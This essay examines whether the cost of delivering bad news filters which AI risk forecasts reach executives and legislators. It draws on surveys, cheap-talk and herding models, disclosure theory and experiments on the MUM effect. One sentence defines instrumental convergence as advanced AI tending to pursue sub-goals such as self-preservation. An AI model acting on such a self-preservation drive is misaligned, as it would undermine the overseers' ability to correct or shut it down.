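# Does the social cost of bad news filter which AI risk forecasts reach decision-makers?

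## How an AI risk estimate reaches a decision-maker

A risk estimate is a stated probability, or range of probabilities, that a defined harm will happen by a defined date. Researchers at AI companies, academics and professional forecasters produce such estimates about artificial intelligence, and some put the chance of human extinction at one in ten or more. The people who could act on these estimates, mainly company executives, legislators, ministers and their officials, rarely make their own and depend on the ones that reach them. It matters little if some estimates don't reach them, as long as those are similar to the ones that do. But if the missing estimates are generally higher or lower, decision-makers will misjudge the danger and have no easy way of noticing.

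People disagree about whether AI companies understate or overstate the risk in public. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and voice fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Critics mentioned in the same article believe that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favours incumbents.

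A filter here is any process that makes an estimate's chance of reaching a decision-maker depend on its content. A downward filter removes or lowers high estimates of risk, so the decision-maker underestimates the risk, while an upward filter favours high estimates and has the opposite effect. Most filters work through a selection effect, the error that arises when cases are more likely to reach an observer if they have certain values of the quantity the observer wants to measure.

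A risk estimate is easy to misread without a "defined harm" and a "defined date". Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance of this by 2100 if AI capabilities progress slowly and 10% if they progress rapidly. Without the assumptions about progress, those two answers would look like a disagreement. Much public debate instead uses p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* puts Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% chance of extinction beside Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These figures refer to different harms,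 and neither has a date.

### Five stages

An expert forms an estimate and states it, someone asks for it or invites the expert to give it, an intermediary passes it on, and the decision-maker believes it or doesn't. The order can vary, since survey researchers ask for estimates before experts state them. At each stage, someone may face a messenger cost, which is what a person loses in liking, career, money or access by delivering an unwelcome estimate.

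Selection begins while experts are still forming their views, because people choose their fields. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to enter the field, so its experts probably expect human-level AI too soon, perhaps by decades. The direction of the effect on risk estimates is less clear. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests that understanding the technical difficulties could raise AI researchers' estimates, while career selection and a sense that the problem is tractable could lower them. Familiarity with the arguments may also matter. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned knew the least about AI safety concepts. Some 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence",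 the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and the correlation doesn't show whether people are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments or don't study the arguments because they already find them weak. At this stage, the social cost of bad news is only anticipated, as researchers who came to think their work endangered people would have to decide what to do about their jobs.

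People risk the social penalty for bad news when they state their estimate. Psychologists call the tendency to delay, soften or withhold bad news the MUM effect, from Rosen and Tesser's 1970 label "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". This reluctance need not involve career concerns. *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, a 309-person experiment, found that it was more consistent with a private fear of distressing the recipient than with worry about one's own image. In AI, however, a lot of money can be at stake. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested, although that loss came from resigning rather than from voicing his concerns, and colleagues who backed him publicly kept their jobs. One of them, Samuel Marks, took the precaution of writing in a personal capacity, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies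 are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026).

Concern for reputation may have the same effect. Rob Bensinger, in the discussion of his *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021), guessed that experts sound like sober scientists when they call a danger improbable but worth attention, and like doomsday prophets when they call it probable. He added that if the first few people to speak happen to be optimists, they set a precedent that leads other optimists to speak up and pessimists to hold back. Taken far enough, this produces pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that few others share it.

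People who are calm about AI also have a reason to stay silent, because they have nothing to announce. AI Impacts (2015) made this point about timelines, noting that people who expect human-level AI only after 2050 may never say so, and their predictions then go uncounted. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* compared public statements with surveys, which do count such people, and very roughly estimated that the survey medians were later by less than a decade. This filter favours more dramatic claims, although an early date for human-level AI is not the same as a high risk.

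Survey designers, conference organisers and committee clerks then choose whom to invite. An organiser who invites someone with unwelcome views risks the audience's goodwill. Elicitation, the procedure for asking forecasters for estimates and rewarding their answers, is prone to non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who do not. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 AI researchers to one survey, and 2,778 took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes two prominent people who did not. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scholarly association, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally ignores strangers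 who email her requests for more work. Dietterich's absence skews the result because it depends on his views, but Mitchell's does not necessarily do so.

Few surveys check whether the people who do not respond hold different views from those who do. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reports a poll from more than a decade earlier, is an exception. The poll's organisers suspected that people who thought human-level AI unlikely had not responded, so they pressed 28 non-respondents by personal email. Only three answered, and their answers did not support the suspicion, but three people are too few to settle it.

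Invitation lists can be even more selective. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. According to the write-up, such a group leans towards people who already think the danger deserves their careers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, warns of a similar bias among experts who volunteer. The visible evidence at this stage therefore leans towards a filter that favours higher estimates. But that evidence comes from surveys about AI risk, and a company or ministry that picks its own advisers could easily favour lower ones.

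Managers, advisers, journalists and executives then pass the estimate on. They take on the social cost of delivering bad news, often without the expertise to defend the number when someone challenges it. They also aggregate many estimates into what a decision-maker sees, which can lose much of the information in them. In the AI Impacts survey, half the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more to extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to Scientific American's summary, headlines reported that researchers gave a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, which left out both disempowerment and the range of respondents' estimates.

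Executives also inform decision-makers about AI risk when they testify. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) records that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged senators in 2023 to adopt licensing and external audits, but told lawmakers in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. He may have changed his mind about policy and not about risk, but a legislator trying to judge the danger from his testimony would probably have come away with a different impression each time.

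Finally, the decision-maker has to believe the estimate. Believing a high one may mean delaying a product or using up political influence to prevent a harm that never comes, so it is easier to doubt the messenger's motives. When Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, many people took it for a gaffe or for fear marketing before a share sale, Axios reported. The Pentagon's chief technology officer dismissed the wider warning as a "doom loop", while Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

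People can also believe a claim more strongly than the evidence supports. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) applies what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one, so an official can't judge whether an estimate is right by the size of its audience.

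### Silence, shading and rejection

Three things can keep a high estimate from having any influence, and people who complain of suppression tend to conflate them. Silence means the expert has an estimate but doesn't give it. Shading means the expert reports a milder or stronger estimate than the one they privately hold. Rejection for poor quality means someone heard the estimate and set it aside because the reasoning or the definition was weak.

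An official can reject a forecast for its weak method without filtering out bad news. Dietterich, for example, doubts that most people who answer these surveys carry out a careful risk analysis, and an official could fairly discard their answers for that reason. But the choice of test can tilt the result, even when each test seems like reasonable quality control. On Field's data, a panel that dropped everyone unfamiliar with AI safety concepts would lose many of its least worried members, while one that required deep familiarity with machine-learning methods would lose slightly more of its most worried ones. One fair check is to ask whether the official would have rejected a low estimate with equally thin reasoning on the same grounds.

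### A worked example

The table shows how many of 100 hypothetical experts a decision-maker could expect to hear from in two cases. Forty of the experts privately hold a risk estimate of 2%, forty hold 10% and twenty hold 30%. In the first case, voicing a high estimate carries a social penalty, so the three groups speak with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. In the second, only alarming estimates attract attention, so the probabilities are reversed to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

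| Private estimate | All experts | Heard, high estimates costly | Heard, high estimates rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| 10% | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 30% | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Number | 100 | 56 | 44 |
| Mean | 10.8% | 6.9% | 15.8% |
| Median | 10% | 2% | 10% |

Everyone who speaks in this example tells the truth. The distortion comes entirely from who stays quiet, and its size follows a simple rule. Write *x* for an expert's estimate, *s* for that expert's chance of speaking, and *s̄* for the average chance of speaking. Then

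$$\text{mean heard} = \text{mean of all} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,x)}{\bar{s}}$$

where the covariance measures how far speaking and estimate rise together. With costly alarm it is about −2.2 percentage points; dividing by 0.56 gives a shift of −3.9. With rewarded alarm it is +2.2, and dividing by 0.44 gives +5.0. If every expert spoke with the same probability, even a low one such as 0.3, the covariance would be zero and the thirty or so voices would give the right mean on average. A low response rate is therefore not proof of bias, and 56 replies out of 100, far better than most of the surveys above managed, is no protection against it.

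The median changes less predictably. It falls from 10% to 2% under the downward filter but stays at 10% under the upward one, so the median can stay the same even when the sample is badly skewed.

Shading an estimate is even harder to detect than staying silent. If all 100 experts speak, but the twenty who believe 30% say 10%, the mean is 6.8%. That is almost the same as the mean when some stayed silent, but now no expert is missing. These probabilities are invented. A real decision-maker sees only one of the "heard" columns, and can correct it with weights or bounds only by knowing or assuming something about who kept quiet.

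### Four signs of a downward filter

Nobody can directly count the experts who stay silent, so the evidence has to come from comparisons. Four patterns would point to a filter that lowers the risk estimates reaching decision-makers, but each can also have other causes.

Private estimates may be higher than public ones. Coxon's remark about executives is one such claim. A commenter on Bensinger's survey admitted to a smaller example from their own conversations. They twice gave uncharacteristically low probabilities of transformative AI, without intending to, when talking to people who seemed likely to balk at high ones. The gap may also have an innocent explanation, since many published estimates cover only one kind of accident or only the next hundred years, while a private remark may cover every way AI could go wrong.

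Anonymous estimates may run higher than named ones, but a gap between the two is weak evidence by itself that anonymity raises estimates, because anonymous surveys also differ widely from each other. Bensinger put two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and published the 44 replies without names. The median estimate of the chance that the future loses most of its value was 20% because of too little technical safety research, and 30% because of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted. A reader who kept a database of earlier estimates, mostly from staff of the same organisations, ranked these results about fourth highest of fifteen. The same reader pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had notably lower results, including one of 75 respondents with a median of 10%. That survey had different respondents and asked different questions. Among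 respondents who named an employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey and 1 of 43 in the other worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute's staff gave a median answer of 70% to Bensinger's second question.

People who have left a company may give higher estimates than people who stayed. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about risk, as Lichtenberg recounts. Such a gap could arise even if employees don't hold back, because worry may cause people to leave. Hinton had also just revised his view of how soon general AI would come, which could explain both his departure and his warning. People who stay don't always sound calmer, either. Hubinger gave a figure of more than 10% within a decade as a current employee. Comparing the same person's estimates before and after departure would be a better test than comparing people who left with people who stayed.

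In the fourth pattern, the estimate falls at each level of a hierarchy. The physicist Richard Feynman described the classic case in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put the chance of main engine failure at 1 in 300, while the managers they reported to put it at 1 in 100,000. A fall like this can be innocent if managers know of safeguards elsewhere in the system that an engineer working on one part cannot see, but Feynman thought NASA management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy".

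In the one public remark on this question about AI companies, Marks wrote that more senior employees are, in general, more concerned. If he is right, the hierarchy inside these companies does not reduce concern as NASA's did. But Marks was describing what senior people believe, while Coxon complained about what they tell the press. Both can be true, in which case the concern would be lost when the companies speak to outsiders.

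## Theory: when forecasters gain by hiding or exaggerating bad news

Experts decide whether to give an estimate, and how strong to make it, based partly on what they expect to happen to them afterwards. Economists model this choice as a game between a sender, who knows something, and a receiver, who has to act without knowing it. They look for an equilibrium, in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone. In most of these models the message is "cheap talk", meaning that sending it carries no direct penalty and the receiver can't check it. The models differ mainly in what the sender wants.

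### Wanting a different decision

In the cheap-talk model from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the sender wants the receiver to make a different choice from the one the receiver would make with all the facts. For instance, an AI company's head of safety might want a regulator to act as if the danger were a little lower than it is. The regulator knows this and would adjust any exact figure upwards, which would tempt the head of safety to understate the danger further, so exact figures lose their credibility. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found and corrected mistakes in the proof, and the theorem stands.

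In a simple example, the danger is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the decision and its own ideal. The regulator's ideal decision equals the danger, and the head of safety's is always 0.1 lower. At most two messages are then credible, "below 0.7" and "above 0.7", and the regulator responds with the midpoints, 0.35 and 0.85. When the danger is exactly 0.7, the head of safety wants 0.6, which is equally far from both responses. At any other level, the head of safety does better by sending the true message. The reassuring message covers most of the scale, so it conveys less than the alarming one, which runs against the sender's preference for lower decisions. If the gap between the two ideals shrinks to 0.01, up to seven messages are credible, and if it is 0.25 or more, none is. Crawford and Sobel found that, in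 general, talk can carry more information when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

The regulator in this example loses detail but isn't misled on average, because the two responses average 0.5, the same as the true danger. This distinction also matters in most of the other models. A filter destroys information even if the reader understands it, and if the reader doesn't notice it, it also biases the reader's beliefs.

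### Agreeing with the supervisor

Employees can distort their reports even when they have no stake in the decision. In Prendergast (1993), *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, a firm wants to reward workers for the effort of finding things out but must rely on a supervisor's subjective judgement. A supervisor who compares the report with their own impression will think better of a worker who agrees. Suppose a safety researcher's tests point to a 20% risk and the researcher has inferred that the supervisor would put it at about 5%. The researcher then gains by reporting a figure closer to 5%. This incentive doesn't depend on anyone disliking bad news, because if the supervisor had believed the risk was 40%, the researcher would have gained by reporting a figure above 20%.

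Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and keep its workers honest. But Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) argued in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports. So the trade-off isn't inevitable, although the fact that such a contract is possible doesn't show that employers use it.

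Levitt and Snyder (1997) studied warnings more directly in *Is no news bad news?* A project manager chooses how hard to work and then privately learns how likely the project is to succeed. The employer hears the manager's report and can cancel the project. The best contract pays the manager most for success, less for giving a warning, and least for a failure that came without warning. If the employer uses the warning only to prepare for failure, getting it costs nothing extra, because the project continues and the employer can judge the manager's work by the result. If the employer cancels the project, there is no result to judge, so a manager who did little work can escape the consequences by warning in time.

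Warnings therefore become expensive exactly when the employer acts on them. Levitt and Snyder found that an employer should, if it can make a binding promise, commit in advance to continuing some projects that it expects to lose money. An employer that can't may do best to stop asking for warnings. An AI company that cancels a release because an employee sees a 10% chance of disaster faces the same problem, since it won't learn whether the release would have been safe.

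### Looking unbiased

Honest advisers may also hold back a true message because it would make them look biased. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser who has the same goals as the decision-maker and will advise them again, but the decision-maker can't rule out that the adviser is biased in a known direction.

Suppose an official thinks high and low danger equally likely. The official also thinks it equally likely that the adviser is honest or is an alarmist who always wants stronger action. The adviser's evidence points the right way three times in four. For now, let honest advisers report what their evidence suggests and alarmists always say "high". Morris's formulas then give these results:

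| The adviser says | What turns out to be true | Official's belief that the adviser is honest |
|---|---|---|
| (before any advice) | | 50% |
| High | High | 43% |
| High | Low | 20% |
| Low | Either | 100% |

An adviser who raises the alarm loses credibility even after being proved right, because an alarmist would have said the same. The official also discounts the warning, raising their estimate from 50% to only 58%. The same warning from an adviser known to be honest would have justified 75%.

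Honest advisers who want a hearing next year therefore have a reason to say "low" today, even if they care nothing for career or popularity. The official then has more reason to doubt anyone who still says "high", since fewer of those people are honest. Morris proved that if future decisions matter enough compared with the present one, honest advisers avoid saying "high" so much that, in equilibrium, the official learns nothing from either message.

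An official may still be right to keep track of which advisers seem biased. Morris points out that concern for reputation can restrain biased advisers, and that their advice helps the official recognise them later. These benefits can outweigh the loss of honest warnings.

The result depends on evidence being "soft", such as an expert's judgement. If advisers could later prove what they had seen, concern for reputation could make them tell the truth. The result also depends on everyone knowing which bias the official suspects, and in AI the suspected bias varies with the audience. An honest employee of an AI company has a reason to sound calm to someone who thinks AI companies exaggerate danger to raise their valuations, but a reason to sound worried to someone who suspects them of hiding it. When advisers may be suspected of either bias and have more than two possible messages, Morris expects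 them to cluster in the middle.

### Looking well informed

Forecasters also want to seem competent. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who care about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. In their model, two managers decide in turn. Each is either smart, with useful information, or dumb, with only noise, and neither knows their own type. The key assumption is that smart agents see "a piece of the same truth", as Moreno de Barreda (2011) puts it in her lecture slides *Reputational Herding*. Smart managers therefore tend to agree, so a manager who chooses differently looks more likely to be dumb, whereas managers who are wrong together share the blame.

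A later comment by Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), also called *Herd Behavior and Investment*, corrected this account by showing that herding doesn't require smart people to have overlapping information. Suppose everyone starts out 55% confident that the danger is low, and each expert's independent evidence is right 60% of the time. Ana sees reassuring evidence and says "low", which raises everyone's confidence to 65%. Ben then sees alarming evidence, which lowers his confidence back to 55%. He still says "low", because that answer is more likely to make him look competent. Listeners learn nothing from his forecast, since he would have said "low" whatever he had seen. Carla is therefore in the same position as Ben was and also says "low" whatever she sees, so the three matching forecasts reflect only Ana's evidence.

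If Ana had seen alarming evidence and said "high", Ben would have reported his own evidence honestly, and if he had also said "high", that would have started a herd in the other direction. The filter here depends on the starting belief and the order of speaking, which fits Bensinger's guess that the first few experts to speak set a precedent. Asking for probabilities would help if people gave them honestly. Ben would have said 55% rather than 65%, which would have revealed that he had seen something alarming.

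People can herd without caring about their reputations. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, describe how a few early optimists can sway a pessimistic majority of investors, who take the optimists' choices as evidence. Anonymity might protect Ben from looking foolish, but it wouldn't stop this kind of copying. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* models people with a high reputation as herding less, because they trust their own information more and can better survive being wrong.

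Reputation and competition push numerical forecasts in opposite directions. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) assume that forecasters share a public expectation, each has private evidence, and everyone later sees the true value. For example, the public might expect economic growth of 2%, while a forecaster's private evidence alone suggests 4%. In the table, *τ* is the precision of the private evidence and *ν* is the precision of the public expectation. The last column assumes the two are equally precise.

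| What earns the reward | Weight on private evidence | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Being accurate | *τ*/(*τ*+*ν*) | 3.0% |
| Looking well informed to readers who expect honesty | [*τ*/(*τ*+*ν*)]² | 2.5% |
| Coming closest in a large contest | [√(*τ*²+4*ντ*) − *τ*]/2*ν* | 3.2% |

In the middle row, the forecaster expects growth of 3%, but readers who assume honesty would infer from a 3% forecast that the private evidence pointed to 4%. The forecaster would look more talented if readers thought the evidence had pointed to 3%, matching the growth the forecaster expects. Someone with that evidence would honestly forecast 2.5%, so the forecaster reports 2.5%.

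Forecasters who want to look well informed have an incentive to move their forecasts towards the consensus. If readers understand this, the bias disappears, but the forecasts become too vague for readers to recover the forecaster's exact evidence. In the simplest informative equilibrium, forecasters reveal only whether their evidence lies above or below the public expectation.

In a winner-take-all contest, forecasters who are right share the prize, and fewer are right when the truth is far from what the public expected. Slightly exaggerating how far the truth is from that expectation barely lowers a forecaster's chance of being right, but it means sharing the prize with fewer rivals. Forecasters who know they are talented have another reason to exaggerate. Better information leads to views further from the consensus, so a more extreme forecast can make them look better informed. A reader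 who knew the contest's rules and how good the forecasters' evidence was could work out their honest forecasts exactly.

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the reputational part of this theory in a laboratory experiment, *Looking into Crystal Balls*. As predicted, participants reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. They also behaved in ways the standard theory doesn't predict, so the formulas are a better guide to the direction of a distortion than to its size.

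### When silence gives the news away

Some evidence can be withheld but not faked, such as the result of a safety test that outsiders can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of such evidence to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. Their argument implies that filtering such evidence cannot do harm.

Suppose a company is known to have a verifiable risk estimate and wants outsiders to believe that the risk is low. The estimate is 2% with probability 0.4, 10% with probability 0.4 and 30% with probability 0.2. If every company kept quiet, outsiders would assume the average, 10.8%. A company with an estimate of 2% would then publish it. The companies still silent would have an average estimate of 16.7%, so those with 10% would publish too. After that, only a company with an estimate of 30% would have any reason to stay silent, and outsiders could infer its estimate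 from its silence.

This reasoning fails if the company might not have an estimate. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) introduced that possibility in a model where managers publish good news and withhold bad news. If companies in the same example have an estimate only 60% of the time, those with estimates of 2% or 10% still publish. But outsiders now take silence to mean about 15%, so a company with an estimate of 30% gains by staying silent, because outsiders can't tell it from a company with no estimate.

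Later events sometimes reveal that someone withheld bad news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider what happens when investors learn bad news from another source. Managers may then publish information showing that things aren't as bad as investors fear, which reveals that they had been withholding it. Similarly, an AI company that published a moderately worrying test result only after outsiders reported an alarming one would give people reason to infer that it had withheld its result.

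Individual experts are less consistent than the companies in these models, and some deliver bad news despite the cost. Suppose high and low risk are equally likely and an expert knows which is true with probability 0.6. An informed expert always reports good news but stays silent about bad news half the time. Out of 100 such cases:

| | Expert doesn't know | Expert knows, stays silent | Expert speaks |
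|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high (50) | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Risk is low (50) | 20 | 0 | 30 |

The expert is silent in 55 cases, and the risk is high in 35 of them. Silence should therefore raise the probability of high risk from 50% to 64%:

$$P(\text{high}\mid\text{silence}) = \frac{0.5\,(0.4+0.6\times 0.5)}{0.5\,(0.4+0.6\times 0.5)+0.5\times 0.4}=\frac{0.35}{0.55}\approx 0.64$$

A naive reader treats silence as no news and stays at 50%. Across all 100 cases, that reader's average belief in high risk is 42.5%, when it should be 50%. A reader who allows for hidden bad news is right on average but still loses information, because in 15 cases the expert knew the risk was high and the reader's belief rose only to 64%.

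Correcting for silence requires knowing which news people hold back. If it is the calm experts who stay silent, perhaps because they have nothing to announce, then with the same numbers reversed, silence should lower the probability to 36%. If experts hold back good and bad news equally often, silence should not change the probability.

Silence from more experts would strengthen the inference. If five experts each independently decided to say nothing, the probability of high risk would reach 94%. But five employees of one company may well be silent for the same reason, such as a rule against speaking to outsiders, and their silence would then reveal little more than one person's.

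### Which way the filter points

These models predict that forecasters will sometimes play down bad news and sometimes exaggerate it, depending on their audience and what they are rewarded for. Rewards for conformity move estimates towards what the audience already believes or wants to hear, so forecasters lower their estimates of AI risk for a sceptical minister and raise them for a worried funder. Rewards for standing out move estimates away from the consensus in both directions, which in principle widens the spread without shifting its centre. When the consensus is a small probability, however, there is much more room above it than below. A forecaster who wants attention can answer a consensus of 2% with 30% but can't go below zero, so competition for attention probably favours high estimates of AI risk. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011)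 combines reputation, competition and bias in one framework, and an AI expert may well face all three at once.

Several assumptions fail for AI risk, most obviously that everyone eventually sees the outcome. Most of today's careers will end before anyone can score a forecast of catastrophe by 2100, and nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction. The absence of scoring removes a check on forecasters, but theory doesn't settle whether they will then follow the prevailing view or exaggerate. Brandenburger and Polak (1996) found that managers who care about today's share price make the choices that the stock market already favours, even when they know better. Prendergast and Stole (1996), whose work Ottaviani and Sørensen discuss, found a tendency to exaggerate when the market never sees the truth.

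Whether the truth eventually comes out may also matter less than one would expect to an adviser who fears looking like an alarmist. With the numbers used for Morris's model, the adviser's reputation for honesty starts at 50%. An honest adviser who sees signs of high danger and reports them can expect it to fall to 37% on average if the truth will come out and to 33% if it never will, so most of the fall comes from the message itself.

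Ottaviani and Sørensen also assume that forecasts can't change the outcome and that forecasters don't care what readers do with them. People who warn about AI often hope to change the outcome, and if they succeed, their forecasts will look wrong. Those who want a particular policy have the same motive to slant their forecasts as the sender in Crawford and Sobel's model.

Readers of AI forecasts also lack the information to correct for this distortion. In these models everyone starts from the same belief, so a reader who understands the incentives can often work back to the evidence. But AI experts start from very different beliefs, so a reader who sees an estimate of 30% can't tell whether it comes from strong evidence, an unusual starting belief or a wish to stand out. The models' assumptions fit short-term questions much better, such as whether an AI system will pass a certain test by next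 December. Scoring rules, which reward forecasters by comparing their stated probabilities with what happened, also need questions of that kind.

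## Laboratory experiments on giving and receiving bad news

In the economists' models, forecasters hide or distort bad news because they expect to gain from it. Psychologists have found that people also withhold bad news when they have almost nothing to gain, in experiments where the news concerned a phone call, a friend's exam mark or a stranger's test score. Other experiments have tested how people treat someone who delivers bad news, and how groups behave when everyone can see a warning sign and nobody mentions it.

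### Leaving out the bad part

Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser's *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970) describes one of the first experiments on the MUM effect. An experimenter told each of 36 participants that another participant, who wasn't there, should phone home for good news or, in other sessions, for bad news. After the experimenters left, an actor playing the missing participant walked in. According to *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984), 35 of the 36 told the actor about the message. When the news was good, 82% also said so, but when it was bad, only 26% did, even after the actor asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

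Almost everyone passed on a message, but when the news was bad, most left out the part that mattered. An adviser would do the same by telling a minister that a company's safety team had finished its report on a new AI system, but not that the team put the risk of serious harm at 20%. The minister would feel informed, and anyone who checked later would find that the adviser had mentioned the report.

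In 1972, Tesser, Rosen and Conlee tested whether people's willingness to pass on news depends on who is listening. A participant sat in a waiting room with two actors, one of whom was expecting news. Both actors left, an experimenter gave the participant the message, and one actor came back. When the actor expecting the news returned, every participant passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. When the other actor returned, 85% of participants explained that a call had come and whether the news was good or bad. People were more willing to mention bad news to a bystander than to the person it would hurt. If AI companies work the same way, a worrying test result may circulate among researchers well before it reaches the executive whose product it threatens.

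People are reluctant to pass on bad news even when they won't have to face the recipient. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers left postcards, as if lost, on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Each carried a message that was good or bad for the recipient, and either important or trivial. Except in Madrid, finders returned more of the postcards with good news, but only when the message was important. They had no reason to expect anger or gratitude from the recipient, who was a stranger. More recently, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, people choosing feedback for anonymous online partners preferred feedback that would please the partner. This preference was weaker when the partner was dislikable or when the researchers stressed accuracy.

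### Delay and softening

People who do deliver bad news often take longer to do so. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, cites a 1971 field study in which workers at an agency for disabled people were slower to communicate refusals of aid than approvals. Dibble also timed the delay in live experiments in which participants had to tell someone the score on a phony test. In one experiment, 165 participants gave a high or low score to a close friend or a stranger, and those giving a low score waited longer before speaking.

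Comparing only good news with bad can't show whether people dislike giving bad news or are just eager to give good news, so Dibble added a middling score in another experiment, which had 114 participants. Both delay and reluctance rose steadily as the score fell. If people in an organisation behaved the same way, a manager would hear sooner about the safety tests an AI system passed than about the ones it failed, and might take the early results for the whole picture. Delay matters most when a decision has a deadline, such as a release date or a vote, because otherwise a late estimate can still be useful.

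In Dibble's recordings of the first experiment, participants came closer to shading the news. They questioned whether the test was valid only when the score was low. The test was fake for everyone, so they had no more reason to doubt it than the people who delivered high scores, but doubt gave them a kind way to present a bad result. There are far more reasons to doubt a forecast of AI catastrophe than a test score. An official may sincerely add "of course, these surveys are unreliable" to a 20% estimate but not to a 1% estimate, and the minister will still give the higher number less weight.

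Research on managers shows the same mixture of candour and softening. Head and colleagues report that in experiments by Cynthia Fisher (1979), superiors gave feedback faster when a subordinate had done badly than when one had done well. But Dibble cites the same research as evidence that people distort negative information in a positive direction, so feedback can come quickly and still understate how badly the subordinate did.

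Head and colleagues' own experiment suggests that people behave differently when delivering bad news is part of their job. In it, 35 students played middle managers who received decisions on supervisors' budget requests and had to pass them on to the supervisors in person, by telephone or by memo. The researchers expected the managers to send bad news by memo to keep their distance, but the managers mostly delivered it face to face. For a refused pay rise, they chose a meeting about twice as often as the other two methods combined. The experiment doesn't show that a formal duty removes the MUM effect, because the instructions told the managers to pass on every decision, so they couldn't easily stay silent. The managers were also giving news to subordinates, whereas a safety researcher usually has to report upwards, to someone with influence over the researcher's job.

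### Fear for oneself or concern for the recipient

Anonymity should make people more candid if they hold back to protect themselves, but it may do little if they hold back to spare the recipient, because the estimate will upset the recipient whoever sends it.

Most early experiments suggested that people hesitate to give bad news in order to protect themselves. In *The reluctance to transmit bad news* (1987), Charles Bond and Evan Anderson had participants give test-takers their results. Participants delayed bad results only when the test-taker could see the participant, whereas people who delayed just to avoid causing pain should have done so in both cases. Dibble suspected that this explanation might hold only between strangers, and expected concern for others to matter more among friends. But in the live experiment people delayed about as much with friends as with strangers, which left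 the question open.

Dibble's later experiment, *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, supported the explanation that people hesitate to give bad news out of concern for the recipient. Students imagined that they had accidentally seen a close friend's exam mark, which decided whether the friend would graduate on time. The friend then asked about it in person, by text message or by email. On a seven-point scale, the students' average reluctance to answer was 5.4 when the friend had failed and 2.3 when the friend had passed, a gap of more than two standard deviations. The channel made no detectable difference to their reluctance.

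Dibble then compared three fears as predictors of reluctance. With the other two fears held constant, reluctance was 0.79 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in fear of distressing the friend, and 0.12 higher for the same increase in fear of blame. Fear of making a bad impression did not clearly predict reluctance. The three fears were closely correlated, so the exact contribution of each is uncertain.

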